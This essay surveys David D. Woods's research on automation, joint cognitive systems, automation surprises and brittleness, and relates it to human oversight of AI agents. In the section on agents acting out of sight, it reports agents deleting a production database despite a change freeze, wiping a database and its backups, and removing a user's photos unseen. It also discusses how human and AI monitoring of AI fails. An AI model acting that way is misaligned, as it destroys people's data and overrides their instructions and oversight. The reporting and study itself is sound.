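# David D. Woods's research on automation and its influence on AI safety and human-AI teaming

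## Joint cognitive systems and the substitution myth

David D. Woods is an American safety researcher who studies how people and automated systems fail and recover together in high-risk work. He is an emeritus professor at Ohio State University. His university biography lists studies in aviation, nuclear power, critical care medicine, military and space operations, and, more recently, online software services.

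Woods finished a doctorate in cognitive psychology at Purdue University in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The reactor builder Westinghouse hired him at its research center in Pittsburgh to study how operators handle emergencies and how computers might help them. Woods told the podcaster John Willis, in *Resilience and Complexity*, that when he arrived, a roomful of engineers asked him how people had gone wrong in the accident. He answered that he had left a book on that in his office, although no such book existed. In the early 1980s he and Erik Hollnagel founded cognitive systems engineering, a field that treats people, machines and their work as one system to study and design. He moved to Ohio State in 1988.

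Woods's work bears on several younger fields. Human-AI teaming aims to design AI that shares work and coordinates with people as a partner, not only as a tool. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, mostly through training and testing the model. Woods approaches all of these by first asking what to count as the system.

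### The joint cognitive system

His answer dates from the boom in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a case and returned a diagnosis or a recommendation. In his 1985 *AI Magazine* article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to monitor, plan and change its actions. A person is a cognitive system, and a capable enough program may be one too. When the two work on the same problem, they form a joint cognitive system, which Woods wanted designers to model, build and evaluate as a unit.

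A designer who defines the system as the program alone judges it by whether its answers are usually right, while one who defines it as the person and program together judges it by whether they do better than either could alone.

Woods applied the idea to an imagined computer consultant. The user opens a session, the machine requests data, the user gathers it, the machine returns a solution (perhaps with a justification), and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods pointed out that this design leaves the user with two jobs, gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers, and gives little help with the filtering.

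The person remains responsible for the outcome and formally has the authority to overrule the machine. In practice the person can only accept or reject the machine's answer, and overruling a machine that is usually right can have serious consequences for the person if it was right this time too. Woods expected people in that position either to reject everything, finding grounds to distrust the machine, or to accept everything. He called this the responsibility/authority double-bind, and noted that researchers had already seen it with simpler decision aids. He also reported that very little was known about how well people can tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones. Doing so presumably takes expertise, which people may lose if they no longer make diagnoses themselves. A careful user could solve each case independently and then compare answers, but the person and the machine would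 then be duplicating each other's work when they might have contributed different things.

In one of Woods's examples, a chip layout program takes over the whole job and stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish does not know why the program put anything where it did, and must rethink the problem from the start.

Woods's alternative drew on studies of people advising people. Alty and Coombs had examined how computer users consulted specialists. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the advisor took control, asked for a few facts and gave a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was. Woods therefore favored programs that leave the person in charge and assist as a member of staff would, by critiquing the person's plan, warning of side effects and unmet preconditions, or displaying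 the situation so that trouble is easy to see.

### The argument against substitution

The substitution myth is the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, including Woods, argue against it in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013).

They start from the way tasks depend on one another. People and machines share many of the functions in a complex system, so automating a subtask redistributes work among parties who rely on each other and creates new dependencies. In their example, a household robot may do a good deal unaided, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and step in when it goes wrong, which takes different skills from doing the chore.

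Automation therefore creates work as well as removing it. Someone must supervise the machine, and *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"*, a paper on modeling automation, proposes that engineers include this work in their system models from the outset. Someone must also coordinate around the machine. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, describe an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he had to do an aide's job and call to check. Someone must also recover when the machine fails, often without having followed what led up to the failure.

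Bradshaw and colleagues add that whatever time the machine saves tends to disappear. Woods and Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems: organizations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace, which pushes the system back to the edge of its capacity.

Automation can be worthwhile even if it creates new work, as when a machine saves ten hours and requires one hour of supervision. Bradshaw and colleagues list the promised benefits of automation alongside the complications that follow, but do not estimate the size of either. If the work changes when a machine is introduced, scores for the person alone and the machine alone will not predict how well they perform together.

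Woods and Robert Sorkin had formalized this by 1985. They treated an automated alarm and its human monitor as two decision makers in series. In signal detection theory, a detector has a sensitivity, its ability to separate real events from noise, and a response criterion, the amount of evidence needed to trigger it. Sorkin and Woods found that an alarm's value to the person monitoring it falls quickly when its criterion is biased, even if the detector is sensitive.

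Suppose one reading in a hundred indicates a real fault. If an alarm catches 95% of faults but also sounds on 10% of normal readings, about 9% of its alarms will be correct. With a stricter threshold, the same detector might catch 73% of faults and sound on 1% of normal readings, making about 42% of its alarms correct. The detector catches more faults at the first setting when tested alone, but a busy operator who has learned to expect nine false alarms in ten may well catch more faults with the second.

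Two papers from 2002 turned the argument into advice for designers. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines. They wanted automation designed from the start for observability, which is how easily people can see what it is doing and will do next, and directability, which is how easily they can redirect it when they see a need.

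Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticized the main rival method, in which designers divide work according to a list of what people do better and what machines do better. The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up such a list in 1951. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces its later nickname, MABA-MABA, to the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Dekker and Woods objected that such lists treat automation as a quantity of work to share out, when its real effects are qualitative: it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought designers should ask how to make people and machines get along together.

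The lists also have a practical defect, which *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) draws from Dekker and Woods's critique. People end up with whatever the machine cannot do, plus the job of monitoring it, and people are bad at monitoring for long periods. The paper acknowledges that relative strengths still matter, but it criticizes the lists for treating them as fixed, when who is better placed to do a task can change from one hour to the next.

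### Testing the pair

Woods based most of this argument on field studies and accident investigations because, as he explained to Willis, the settings that interested him had too many interacting factors for hypothesis-testing experiments. The most direct test of the argument, however, is a controlled experiment with 462 participants, which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025.

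The experiment used Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State group has developed since 2020. Evaluators put people and AI together on a set of hard cases, chosen so that the AI does well on some, middlingly on others and very badly on the rest, and they examine each kind of case separately. Here 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring patients remotely. All of them saw vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. They worked under four conditions:

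- no AI help
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- AI annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- the prediction and the annotations together

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. Good performance meant high concern for patients who later had an emergency and low concern for those who did not.

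In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

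A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured each shift in concern as a percentage of a baseline gap. That gap was the difference between how concerned participants were about emergency and non-emergency patients when working without AI. In an invented example, unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of three points. A 100% loss is a shift of three points in the wrong direction, which lowers the emergency's rating to 4, the same as the stable patient's. A 120% loss is a shift of 3.6 points, which lowers it to 3.4, so the nurse now ranks the emergency below the stable patient.

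The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, and the nurses mostly failed to catch its errors on those cases when they saw its predictions. This supports the argument against substitution, because their separate scores would have suggested that the nurses would catch the errors. Given a misleading prediction on a case they would otherwise have found routine, they mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably recognize when the prediction was wrong. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and they do not attribute the errors to laziness or deliberate deferral. This partly answers the question Woods had posed forty years earlier about people as filters.

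It also shows how an average can hide large losses. As an illustration, if the AI helps in nine cases out of ten and misleads in the tenth, the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, give an average gain of (9 × 60 − 108) / 10, or about 43%. A hospital that looked only at that figure would buy the tool. On the same assumptions, the average would stay above zero until the AI misled staff in about 36% of cases.

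It is less clear how widely the result applies. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the students as mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, who took part through a course activity. The analysis accounted for differences in experience, and Morey, Rayo and Woods write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Still, twelve licensed nurses are too few to say much about how a veteran intensive-care nurse would do with a tool they had used for a year and knew well. The participants rated concern but did not treat anyone. A test that deliberately includes bad predictions can measure the harm they do, but not how often they would occur on a ward.

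The display may also have caused some of the harm. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its presence "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might do less harm, which would be a reason to test displays with people, as the group already recommends. The method's developers concede that it is slow, expensive and hard to run well compared with automated tests of an algorithm. They also report that every test so far has exposed significant vulnerabilities, though they are describing their own method.

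### From team players to human-AI teaming

Researchers in this field adopted the vocabulary of teams well before the current wave of AI. Klein and colleagues based their ten challenges on what people need to act together. Partners make a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals and to signal if they intend to drop out. They must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and they must maintain shared knowledge. From these needs, Klein and colleagues derived requirements for machines, including revealing their status and intentions, reading others' signals, negotiating goals, helping to manage attention and limiting the effort of coordination.

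Some of the requirements for making automation a good teammate conflict. A machine that adapts to its user becomes harder for the user to predict. A machine that warns users as it nears its limits has to judge when to do so, because a fixed threshold tends to trigger the warning too early or too late. Woods and his coauthors doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could enter fully into a Basic Compact. At best, they thought, a machine might be a teammate in the way a young child or a novice can be.

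Some later writing draws explicitly on this work. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites the two 2002 papers and the ten challenges, and extends their ideas from one person working with one machine to networks of teams. It predicts that as machines improve and their abilities overlap more with people's, the two will need to work more collaboratively, passing tasks back and forth as circumstances change. In software operations, O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the Machines* quotes Woods on how automated subtasks are part of a larger set of connected tasks and actors.

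Other work resembles Woods's without clearly deriving from it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, holds that an AI system can be a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. This is close to Woods's view, but the report takes its definition of a team from research on human teams by Eduardo Salas and others. In the review *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, business-school researchers Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from passive tools to active collaborators and emphasize AI agents' ability to learn, adapt and operate autonomously. Woods would instead emphasize whether people can see what the agent is doing and redirect it.

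### Is software a teammate?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has worked on interface design for decades, disputes the ten challenges in a book excerpt published as *Hitting the Books*. He argues that human teammates are very different from computers, and doubts that designers can build machines that act as teammates. He prefers "tele-bots", meaning devices under human control. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports a related warning from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan that people who treat robots as peers may grow attached to them, expect them to bear responsibility and misjudge what they are for. Sarkar (2023) objects on political grounds that calling AI a collaborator takes credit away from the people whose labor went into it.

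Much of this is compatible with what Woods and his co-authors wrote. They compared the machine to a child or a novice, and Woods had already put the person in charge in his 1985 article. Observability and directability are also desirable in a tele-bot. The result of the nurse experiment is the same whether the machine is called a tool or a teammate, since a percentage on a screen is clearly a tool and it still changed the nurses' judgment. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, consider the tool-or-teammate debate unproductive and suggest the term "sidekick".

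One real disagreement remains even if the label changes. Klein and colleagues want machines that can negotiate over goals when a situation changes. Shneiderman wants the user to stay in control, and a machine that negotiates with its operator seems to reduce that control. Here the metaphor does affect what designers build, and Shneiderman's caution seems right wherever people are likely to think the machine understands more than it does.

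### Tasks that machines can take over whole

Machines have successfully taken over many tasks entirely. Woods allowed for this as early as 1985, when he called an automated decision system a viable solution where the problem is a dangerous environment. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that designers can reasonably aim to minimize human involvement in some manufacturing jobs. They also mention NASA's Remote Agent, software for spacecraft so distant that radio delays keep controllers on Earth from responding to urgent problems in time. A thermostat also works well on its own within its narrow task, at least until it drifts out of calibration.

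These concessions matter because "automation changes the work" can become a truism, since every machine changes something. The claim is significant where the automated task is closely tied to others, conditions shift, and failures are harmful or hard to notice. An intensive-care ward meets all of these conditions, a thermostat meets none, and much office and software work falls somewhere between. For that work, the argument is a reason to test how automation changes it, but doesn't settle the answer in advance.

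Parts of the older case are also out of date. Bradshaw and colleagues assumed that people would continue to know far more about the world than machines do. The National Academies judged in 2022 that AI would remain inadequate for operating alone in many complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future. Neither forecast is strong evidence now, given how much more AI systems can do. The point about dependence between tasks does not rely on these forecasts, and it applies however capable the machine is, as long as people still have to work with what it produces.

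If people are poor at filtering out a machine's errors, a designer might decide to remove them. Woods himself conceded that a badly coupled person and machine can do worse than the machine alone. In the nurse experiment, removing the nurse would have been a mistake on some cases, because the algorithm was weak where unaided nurses were strong. A better algorithm would have fewer such cases, and at some point the nurse's corrections would no longer outweigh the errors that came with them. The theory of joint cognitive systems doesn't specify where that point lies. Finding it requires testing the machine alone, the person alone, and the two together, on hard cases as well as on average.

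## Automation surprises and human oversight of AI

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its human supervisors did not expect and cannot readily explain. Woods and Nadine Sarter, then a colleague at Ohio State, studied these events in airline cockpits in the 1990s. The nurses in the Ohio State experiment received advice and decided for themselves what to do, but the pilots responsible for an autopilot may find out what it has done only when the aircraft moves. Woods now expects the same pattern from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps on a user's behalf.

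### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Woods attributes automation surprises to a combination of three properties. Automation is strong when it has the authority to act without asking, as when flight software overrides the crew because it calculates that the aircraft is near its limits. It is silent when its observability is low, so the crew cannot follow what it is doing. It is difficult to direct when the crew cannot easily adjust its behavior as conditions change.

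A designer can check observability and directability against the questions that pilots ask. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener supplied two of them in 1989, "What is it doing now?" and "What is it going to do next?" After a surprise, pilots also want to know "Why did it do that?" and "How did we get into this mode?" Pilots can answer all four quickly if the automation is observable, and if it is directable they can also answer "How do I get it to do what I want?" and "How do I stop it from doing this?"

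Switching the automation off is often a poor way to stop it, because flying by hand becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as more of the aircraft depends on software. Woods therefore wants crews to have ways to redirect automation without taking over completely.

### Modes the pilots had not chosen

A modern autopilot has many modes, and the same input can have a different effect in each. On the Airbus A320 as first built, a pilot who dialed in the digits 33 could be asking for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees or at 3,300 feet per minute, depending on the mode. At a typical approach speed, the second descent is about four times as fast as the first. A pilot who confuses the two modes makes a mode error. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, treat this as a designer's error too, and their remedies include better feedback and controls that block inappropriate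 inputs.

Automation can also change mode by itself. A climbing autopilot switches to leveling off as it nears the assigned altitude, and a crew that misses the switch may misjudge what its next command will do. Changes like this, which go beyond anything the pilot specifically commanded, have contributed to incidents and accidents. Sarter and Woods titled a 1995 paper on the problem *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

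Sarter and Woods later studied a more advanced design in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), in which airline pilots flew a full simulated mission on the A320. The pilots still made mode errors and were still surprised by the automation, and the more autonomous design seemed to give them more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all. Sarter and Woods interpreted poor mode awareness as a symptom of a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine, not simply as a failing of the pilot. Unlike accident investigators, researchers using a simulator can watch pilots before anyone knows how the flight will end. But they write such scenarios to provoke difficulties, so the results show that pilots are vulnerable without showing how often they get into trouble on ordinary flights.

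### The 737 MAX and the literal-minded machine

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Woods and Sidney Dekker regard the crashes as a compelling example of automation that was at once strong, silent and difficult to direct.

For the MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS (the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system) to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too far. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading. The aircraft's attitude was normal, but MCAS calculated that the nose was too high and pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. While the false reading lasted, MCAS could push for ten seconds, stop for five, and start again. According to Woods and Dekker, it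 acted twice as strongly as the pilots could with the control column and moved the stabilizer faster than they could counter with their electric trim switches.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and training, so the crew of the first flight, Lion Air 610, did not know it existed. An alert meant to show when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

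After that crash, a new procedure told pilots to cut power to the electric trim and turn the stabilizer back with a hand wheel. The crew of the second flight, Ethiopian Airlines 302, could not turn the wheel because, at their speed, the air pressed too hard on the stabilizer. Their remaining option was to restore the electric trim, which also reactivated MCAS.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of this danger in 1950. A literal-minded machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches its actual situation, so it may take an action that would be right only in a different one. MCAS, for example, issued commands that would have suited an aircraft whose nose really was too high.

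People could say that the automation had worked as designed if they meant only the software, which had processed its input correctly. That definition leaves out the sensor, the missing alert, the manuals and the crew's means of stopping MCAS, and therefore most of the explanation for the crashes. Woods and Dekker think engineers who define automation this narrowly will overestimate how reliable a system is and underestimate how much help its supervisors need.

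A simpler explanation for the MAX crashes is bad engineering. Comparing the two sensors was a standard precaution that would probably have prevented both crashes. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and the company dismissed the concern. Woods and Dekker agree that a direct fix was available, but they object to treating each case as a one-off, since the next automated system may act on a different bad input. They want every risk analysis to include strong, silent, misdirected automation as a major failure in its own right. The crashes illustrate that proposal well, but they cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

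### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its outputs. They must also be able to disregard or reverse those outputs and stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards do not remove.

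The Act entered into force in August 2024, with most high-risk duties originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Putting a person in the process is not enough to satisfy Article 14. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whose approval the system needs before it can proceed from a person who can correct a process that otherwise runs automatically. They argue that Article 14 calls for the second role, held by someone whom the organization has prepared and equipped for it. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is part of the process but does not oversee it. By this standard, the MAX crews did not effectively oversee MCAS either, because they had the authority to intervene but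 lacked the knowledge and the means.

Many of the abilities that Article 14 lists depend on the system as much as on the overseer. For example, an overseer can't interpret information that the system doesn't display, or reverse an action if the system has no way to undo it.

### Agents that act out of sight

AI agents make this dependence more serious because they act between human decisions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 38 incidents, users could not see what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do, and in 81 they could not easily pause, redirect or constrain it.

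Several of these incidents resemble cockpit surprises. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A coding agent from Replit deleted a company's production database even though its user had ordered a freeze on changes. Another coding agent, running in the editor Cursor, deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds, so even someone watching would not have had time to react.

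Wang and colleagues point out that the older research concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas agents take open-ended requests from ordinary users. A pilot can study a list of modes, but no comparable list exists for everything an agent might do with access to someone's files, which makes "What will it do next?" harder to answer.

Human oversight also involves more than real-time monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers also set limits before handing over a task, plan jointly with the agent, and review its work afterward. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents take irreversible actions, and that close oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. Setting limits in advance therefore matters most for actions that are fast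 or irreversible.

In a December 2025 talk, *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods argued that more capable agents do more damage when they misbehave because people delegate more authority to them. He cited the Amazon Web Services outage of October 20, 2025, as an example of how a breakdown in one layer of connected software can take down seemingly unrelated services. He described the current course as "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice."

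His main evidence was a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which traced how mismatches developed between the crew, the automation and the actual situation. They found that automated systems could counteract a crew's attempts to recover and hide the misbehavior of other automated systems. One system could also compensate for another's fault until the aircraft was even harder to recover. Connections between systems could turn apparently redundant equipment into a single point of failure. When control passed to the crew, the transfer could be late, large and abrupt.

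In the aviation cases, automated safeguards sometimes missed the failures they were meant to catch, which delayed the crew's diagnosis. At other times they raised false alerts that prompted the wrong action. Rayo and colleagues concluded that people need new kinds of information when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. This is particularly relevant to AI, where developers increasingly use one model to monitor another. An AI monitor may still be worth having, but its human supervisor has to understand both systems and how they interact.

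Woods proposed displays that show what each agent will do next as events unfold. He also proposed testing how well people and agents coordinate after a disruption. He acknowledged that the displays existed only as custom examples and that there were no tools to build them at scale.

### The overseer's skills

Better displays will not help much if the person reading them has lost the ability to judge the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the skills oversight requires. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and they practice the underlying task less, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which weakens scrutiny further.

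The evidence for this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users, and an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. They also rely on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Together, these sources make the loss of skill plausible, but the proposed training loop is a hypothesis.

Their remedies include asking users to record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, rotating staff, and having people regularly do the task without AI. They also suggest "guardian agents" that watch for signs that oversight is failing. Rayo's warning about automated safeguards applies to this proposal.

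The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest situations while depriving them of practice. Bainbridge focused on how automation affects people, whereas Woods concentrates on what the machine shows them and lets them do. Both accounts can be true. For example, even a Boeing 737 MAX pilot in perfect practice would not have known about MCAS.

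The reference lists of recent oversight papers show that Woods has influenced this area, but only to a limited extent. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge, Mica Endsley and Raja Parasuraman, but not Woods or Sarter. Gaube and colleagues cite the same three researchers but not Woods, although they do cite *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, which builds on his work. Baum and Laux cite Bainbridge and Parasuraman but not Woods. Wang and colleagues do cite Sarter and Woods on mode error and automation surprise, and they take observability and directability from the ten challenges. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also cites Sarter and Woods, but it comes from Rayo and Morey's group, so it is not independent evidence of influence.

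### What accident cases can show

Accidents are a biased sample because nobody investigates the flight on which software kept a tired crew from stalling. Flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, though better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, and a reader of crash reports would not guess that record. Rayo's 18 cases have the same limitation. The findings Woods presented mostly show what automation *can* do to a crew, not how often it does so or how often it helps. Wang and colleagues likewise decline to estimate how common agent failures are, since their databases contain only reported failures.

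How often surprises happen is also a separate question from how much harm they do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crew meets a surprise once in 200 flights and that one surprise in a million ends in a crash. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would then have about 1,800 surprises a year and one such crash in roughly 550 years. Investigators would be right to look for surprises after a crash, even though most pilots could correctly call them harmless.

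Woods can reply that the safety record partly reflects crews who noticed a problem and recovered. Rayo and colleagues found that flight crews are central to resolving automation's misbehavior, usually by reconfiguring the automation. These recoveries may not appear in the statistics, so the record can make the automation look better than it would without the crews. Woods also wants airlines to keep the benefits of automation and add safeguards. This answer is reasonable, but the numbers are still missing.

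*Behind Human Error* acknowledges this in its foreword, a parable in which enlightened experts blame an accident on designers and managers instead of the operator. A small voice reminds the experts that they have the benefit of hindsight, and the managers ask how anyone knows the fixes will be worth their cost. The experts have no ready answer to either. Accident cases are good evidence that a mechanism exists and can cause deaths, but deciding how much to spend on preventing it requires data from ordinary operations, including successful interventions.

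### The dispute over measurement

Woods prefers studying cases to running laboratory experiments, and this has involved him in a longer debate about method. In the preface to *Behind Human Error*, he and his coauthors question how much the biases of college students doing artificial tasks can explain about a disaster. They add that no researcher in this area is a detached observer, because every conclusion implies that someone should change how they work.

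Dekker and Woods (2002) and Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized some of the field's most popular concepts as folk models, familiar labels that seem to explain more than they do. For example, an investigator might say that a crew missed a mode change because it had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is that the crew missed the change, the explanation is circular.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are viable concepts with strong empirical support. Researchers can measure them through behavior, physiology and questionnaires, separately from how well someone performs. For instance, an experimenter can freeze a simulator, ask the pilot which mode is active, and see whether wrong answers predict later errors.

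That reply works when researchers take the measurement before they know the outcome. The criticism still applies to accident reports that infer a state of mind from the crash. It also applies to Woods's own vocabulary, since "poor observability" explains little if the only evidence for it is that the crew was surprised. Joint Activity Testing partly answers this criticism by measuring performance under set conditions. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work from both sides of the debate, the 2008 defense and the ten challenges.

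### Relying on better machines

If people supervise reliable machines badly, another remedy is to be more selective about which machines to use. In a 2019 paper that Gaube and colleagues cite, John Zerilli and colleagues argue that, except in special circumstances, organizations should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions only if the tools are significantly better than people at the task. Supervision would then matter less because the tools would make fewer errors for a person to miss.

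Woods would ask under what conditions the machine is better. A literal-minded machine can outperform people in almost every case and still act forcefully on a false model in the few that remain, and its good record will encourage people to give it more authority. As with the nurses' algorithm, people have to test the machine on hard cases to learn where it fails. Even if it passes, they have to decide how much authority to give it, what it may never do, and how to stop it when its inputs become unreliable.

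## Brittleness in driverless cars and military systems

Brittleness is a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past the conditions its builders planned for. Woods thinks most systems are more brittle than the people in charge of them realize. If so, testing a machine on hard cases before giving it authority is necessary but not enough, because some of the cases that matter will be ones nobody thought of.

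A brittle system can make few errors overall. For example, one hypothetical image classifier might be right 90% of the time in all conditions, while another is right 99% of the time in the conditions its developers planned for but only 20% of the time in the 1% of cases that fall outside them. The second classifier is brittle even though its average accuracy is higher, at about 98%. Ordinary errors differ from brittleness because mislabeling one photograph does not make a classifier worse at labeling the next.

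Brittleness also differs from a lack of robustness. In an interview, Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods distinguished robustness, the ability to withstand threats that engineers already understand, from extensibility, the ability to keep performing when they do not yet understand the challenge. A backup generator makes a hospital robust to power cuts but does not help when a new disease arrives. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, existing guidelines called for an aggressive response to low blood oxygen. Doctors learned, partly through an informal network they set up, that this could be an overreaction.

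Making a system more robust can make it more brittle. Woods (2019) takes the phrase "robust yet fragile" from Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who used it for systems that handle the disturbances their designers expected but fail badly on others. Optimizing for expected conditions tends to remove the slack that would help in unexpected ones.

### Graceful extensibility

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, a paper for a 2016 guide to resilience, Woods calls the opposite of brittleness "graceful extensibility", a system's ability to stretch its capacity when surprises challenge its limits. He published the full theory in 2018 as ten "proto-theorems" derived from the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change never stops.

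The theory applies to any unit that has to adapt, such as a person, a team, a machine or a company. The unit has finite resources, so it can handle only a limited range of events, and some events will fall outside that range because the world keeps changing. Woods calls these events model surprises because they show that the unit's model of its world was wrong. A rare flood is not a model surprise if the city has planned for it.

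Responding to events uses up the unit's capacity for maneuver, its remaining ability to handle further events. Once it has none left, the unit is saturated. It may seem to be coping until that point, when one more demand makes it collapse.

A unit can hold some capacity in reserve, but no reserve is large enough for every surprise, so it also needs neighboring units that can tell when it is running short and will give up some of their own capacity to help. An emergency room can handle a busy night alone, but after a mass-casualty event it needs staff, space and diagnostic help from the rest of the hospital. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, describes the same thing in online services, where operators facing a new kind of failure have to improvise changes to the system while it is running.

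Help also has to arrive early. In city firefighting, Woods's example, a commander who waits until the need for more crews is certain has waited too long. Woods calls this breakdown, in which problems grow faster than the responses to them, decompensation. Units can also work at cross-purposes, as when fire crews aim hoses toward each other from opposite sides of a building. They can also get stuck in outdated approaches, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when managers under schedule pressure discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating outside its limits.

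### Doyle's catch

Woods's 2016 article *The Risks of Autonomy* explains how engineers come to overestimate the range of conditions a system can handle. He called the problem "Doyle's catch", after John Doyle, who had described it with David Alderson in 2010. Simulation and prototyping tools are now so good that engineers can demonstrate almost anything if they idealize the conditions enough. A successful demonstration proves that the system can work, but it is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the field, where sensors get dirty, other people behave oddly and several things go wrong together. Woods repeated the point in his December 2025 talk on AI agents, saying that AI developers overestimate their algorithms and underestimate real-world surprises.

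The catch matters less when a system has a long record of real operation. Driverless cars have gone from demonstrations to hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, which makes them a good test of Woods's ideas.

### Cummings on driverless cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised the US road safety regulator, made brittleness central to her criticism of driverless cars. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Her examples include lane markings partly covered by snow, a traffic sign behind a branch, and a stop sign that a vision system read as a 45 mph speed limit after researchers put four stickers on it.

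Cummings attributes the problem to a lack of top-down reasoning, by which people use expectations to fill in what they cannot see. She describes a driverless shuttle that met a truck slowly backing up. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would. The shuttle could not drive in reverse and had no rule for the situation, so the two collided. Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more training examples, but Cummings doubts they can ever collect enough. She also warns regulators against accepting impressive demonstrations in place of testing, a warning similar to Doyle's catch.

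Cummings's argument resembles Woods's but is not evidence of his influence. She does not cite him where she defines brittleness, and she bases her account of reasoning on the work of Jens Rasmussen, another founder of the study of people in complex systems. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she mentions her doctorate on the design of joint human-automated systems, a neighboring field.

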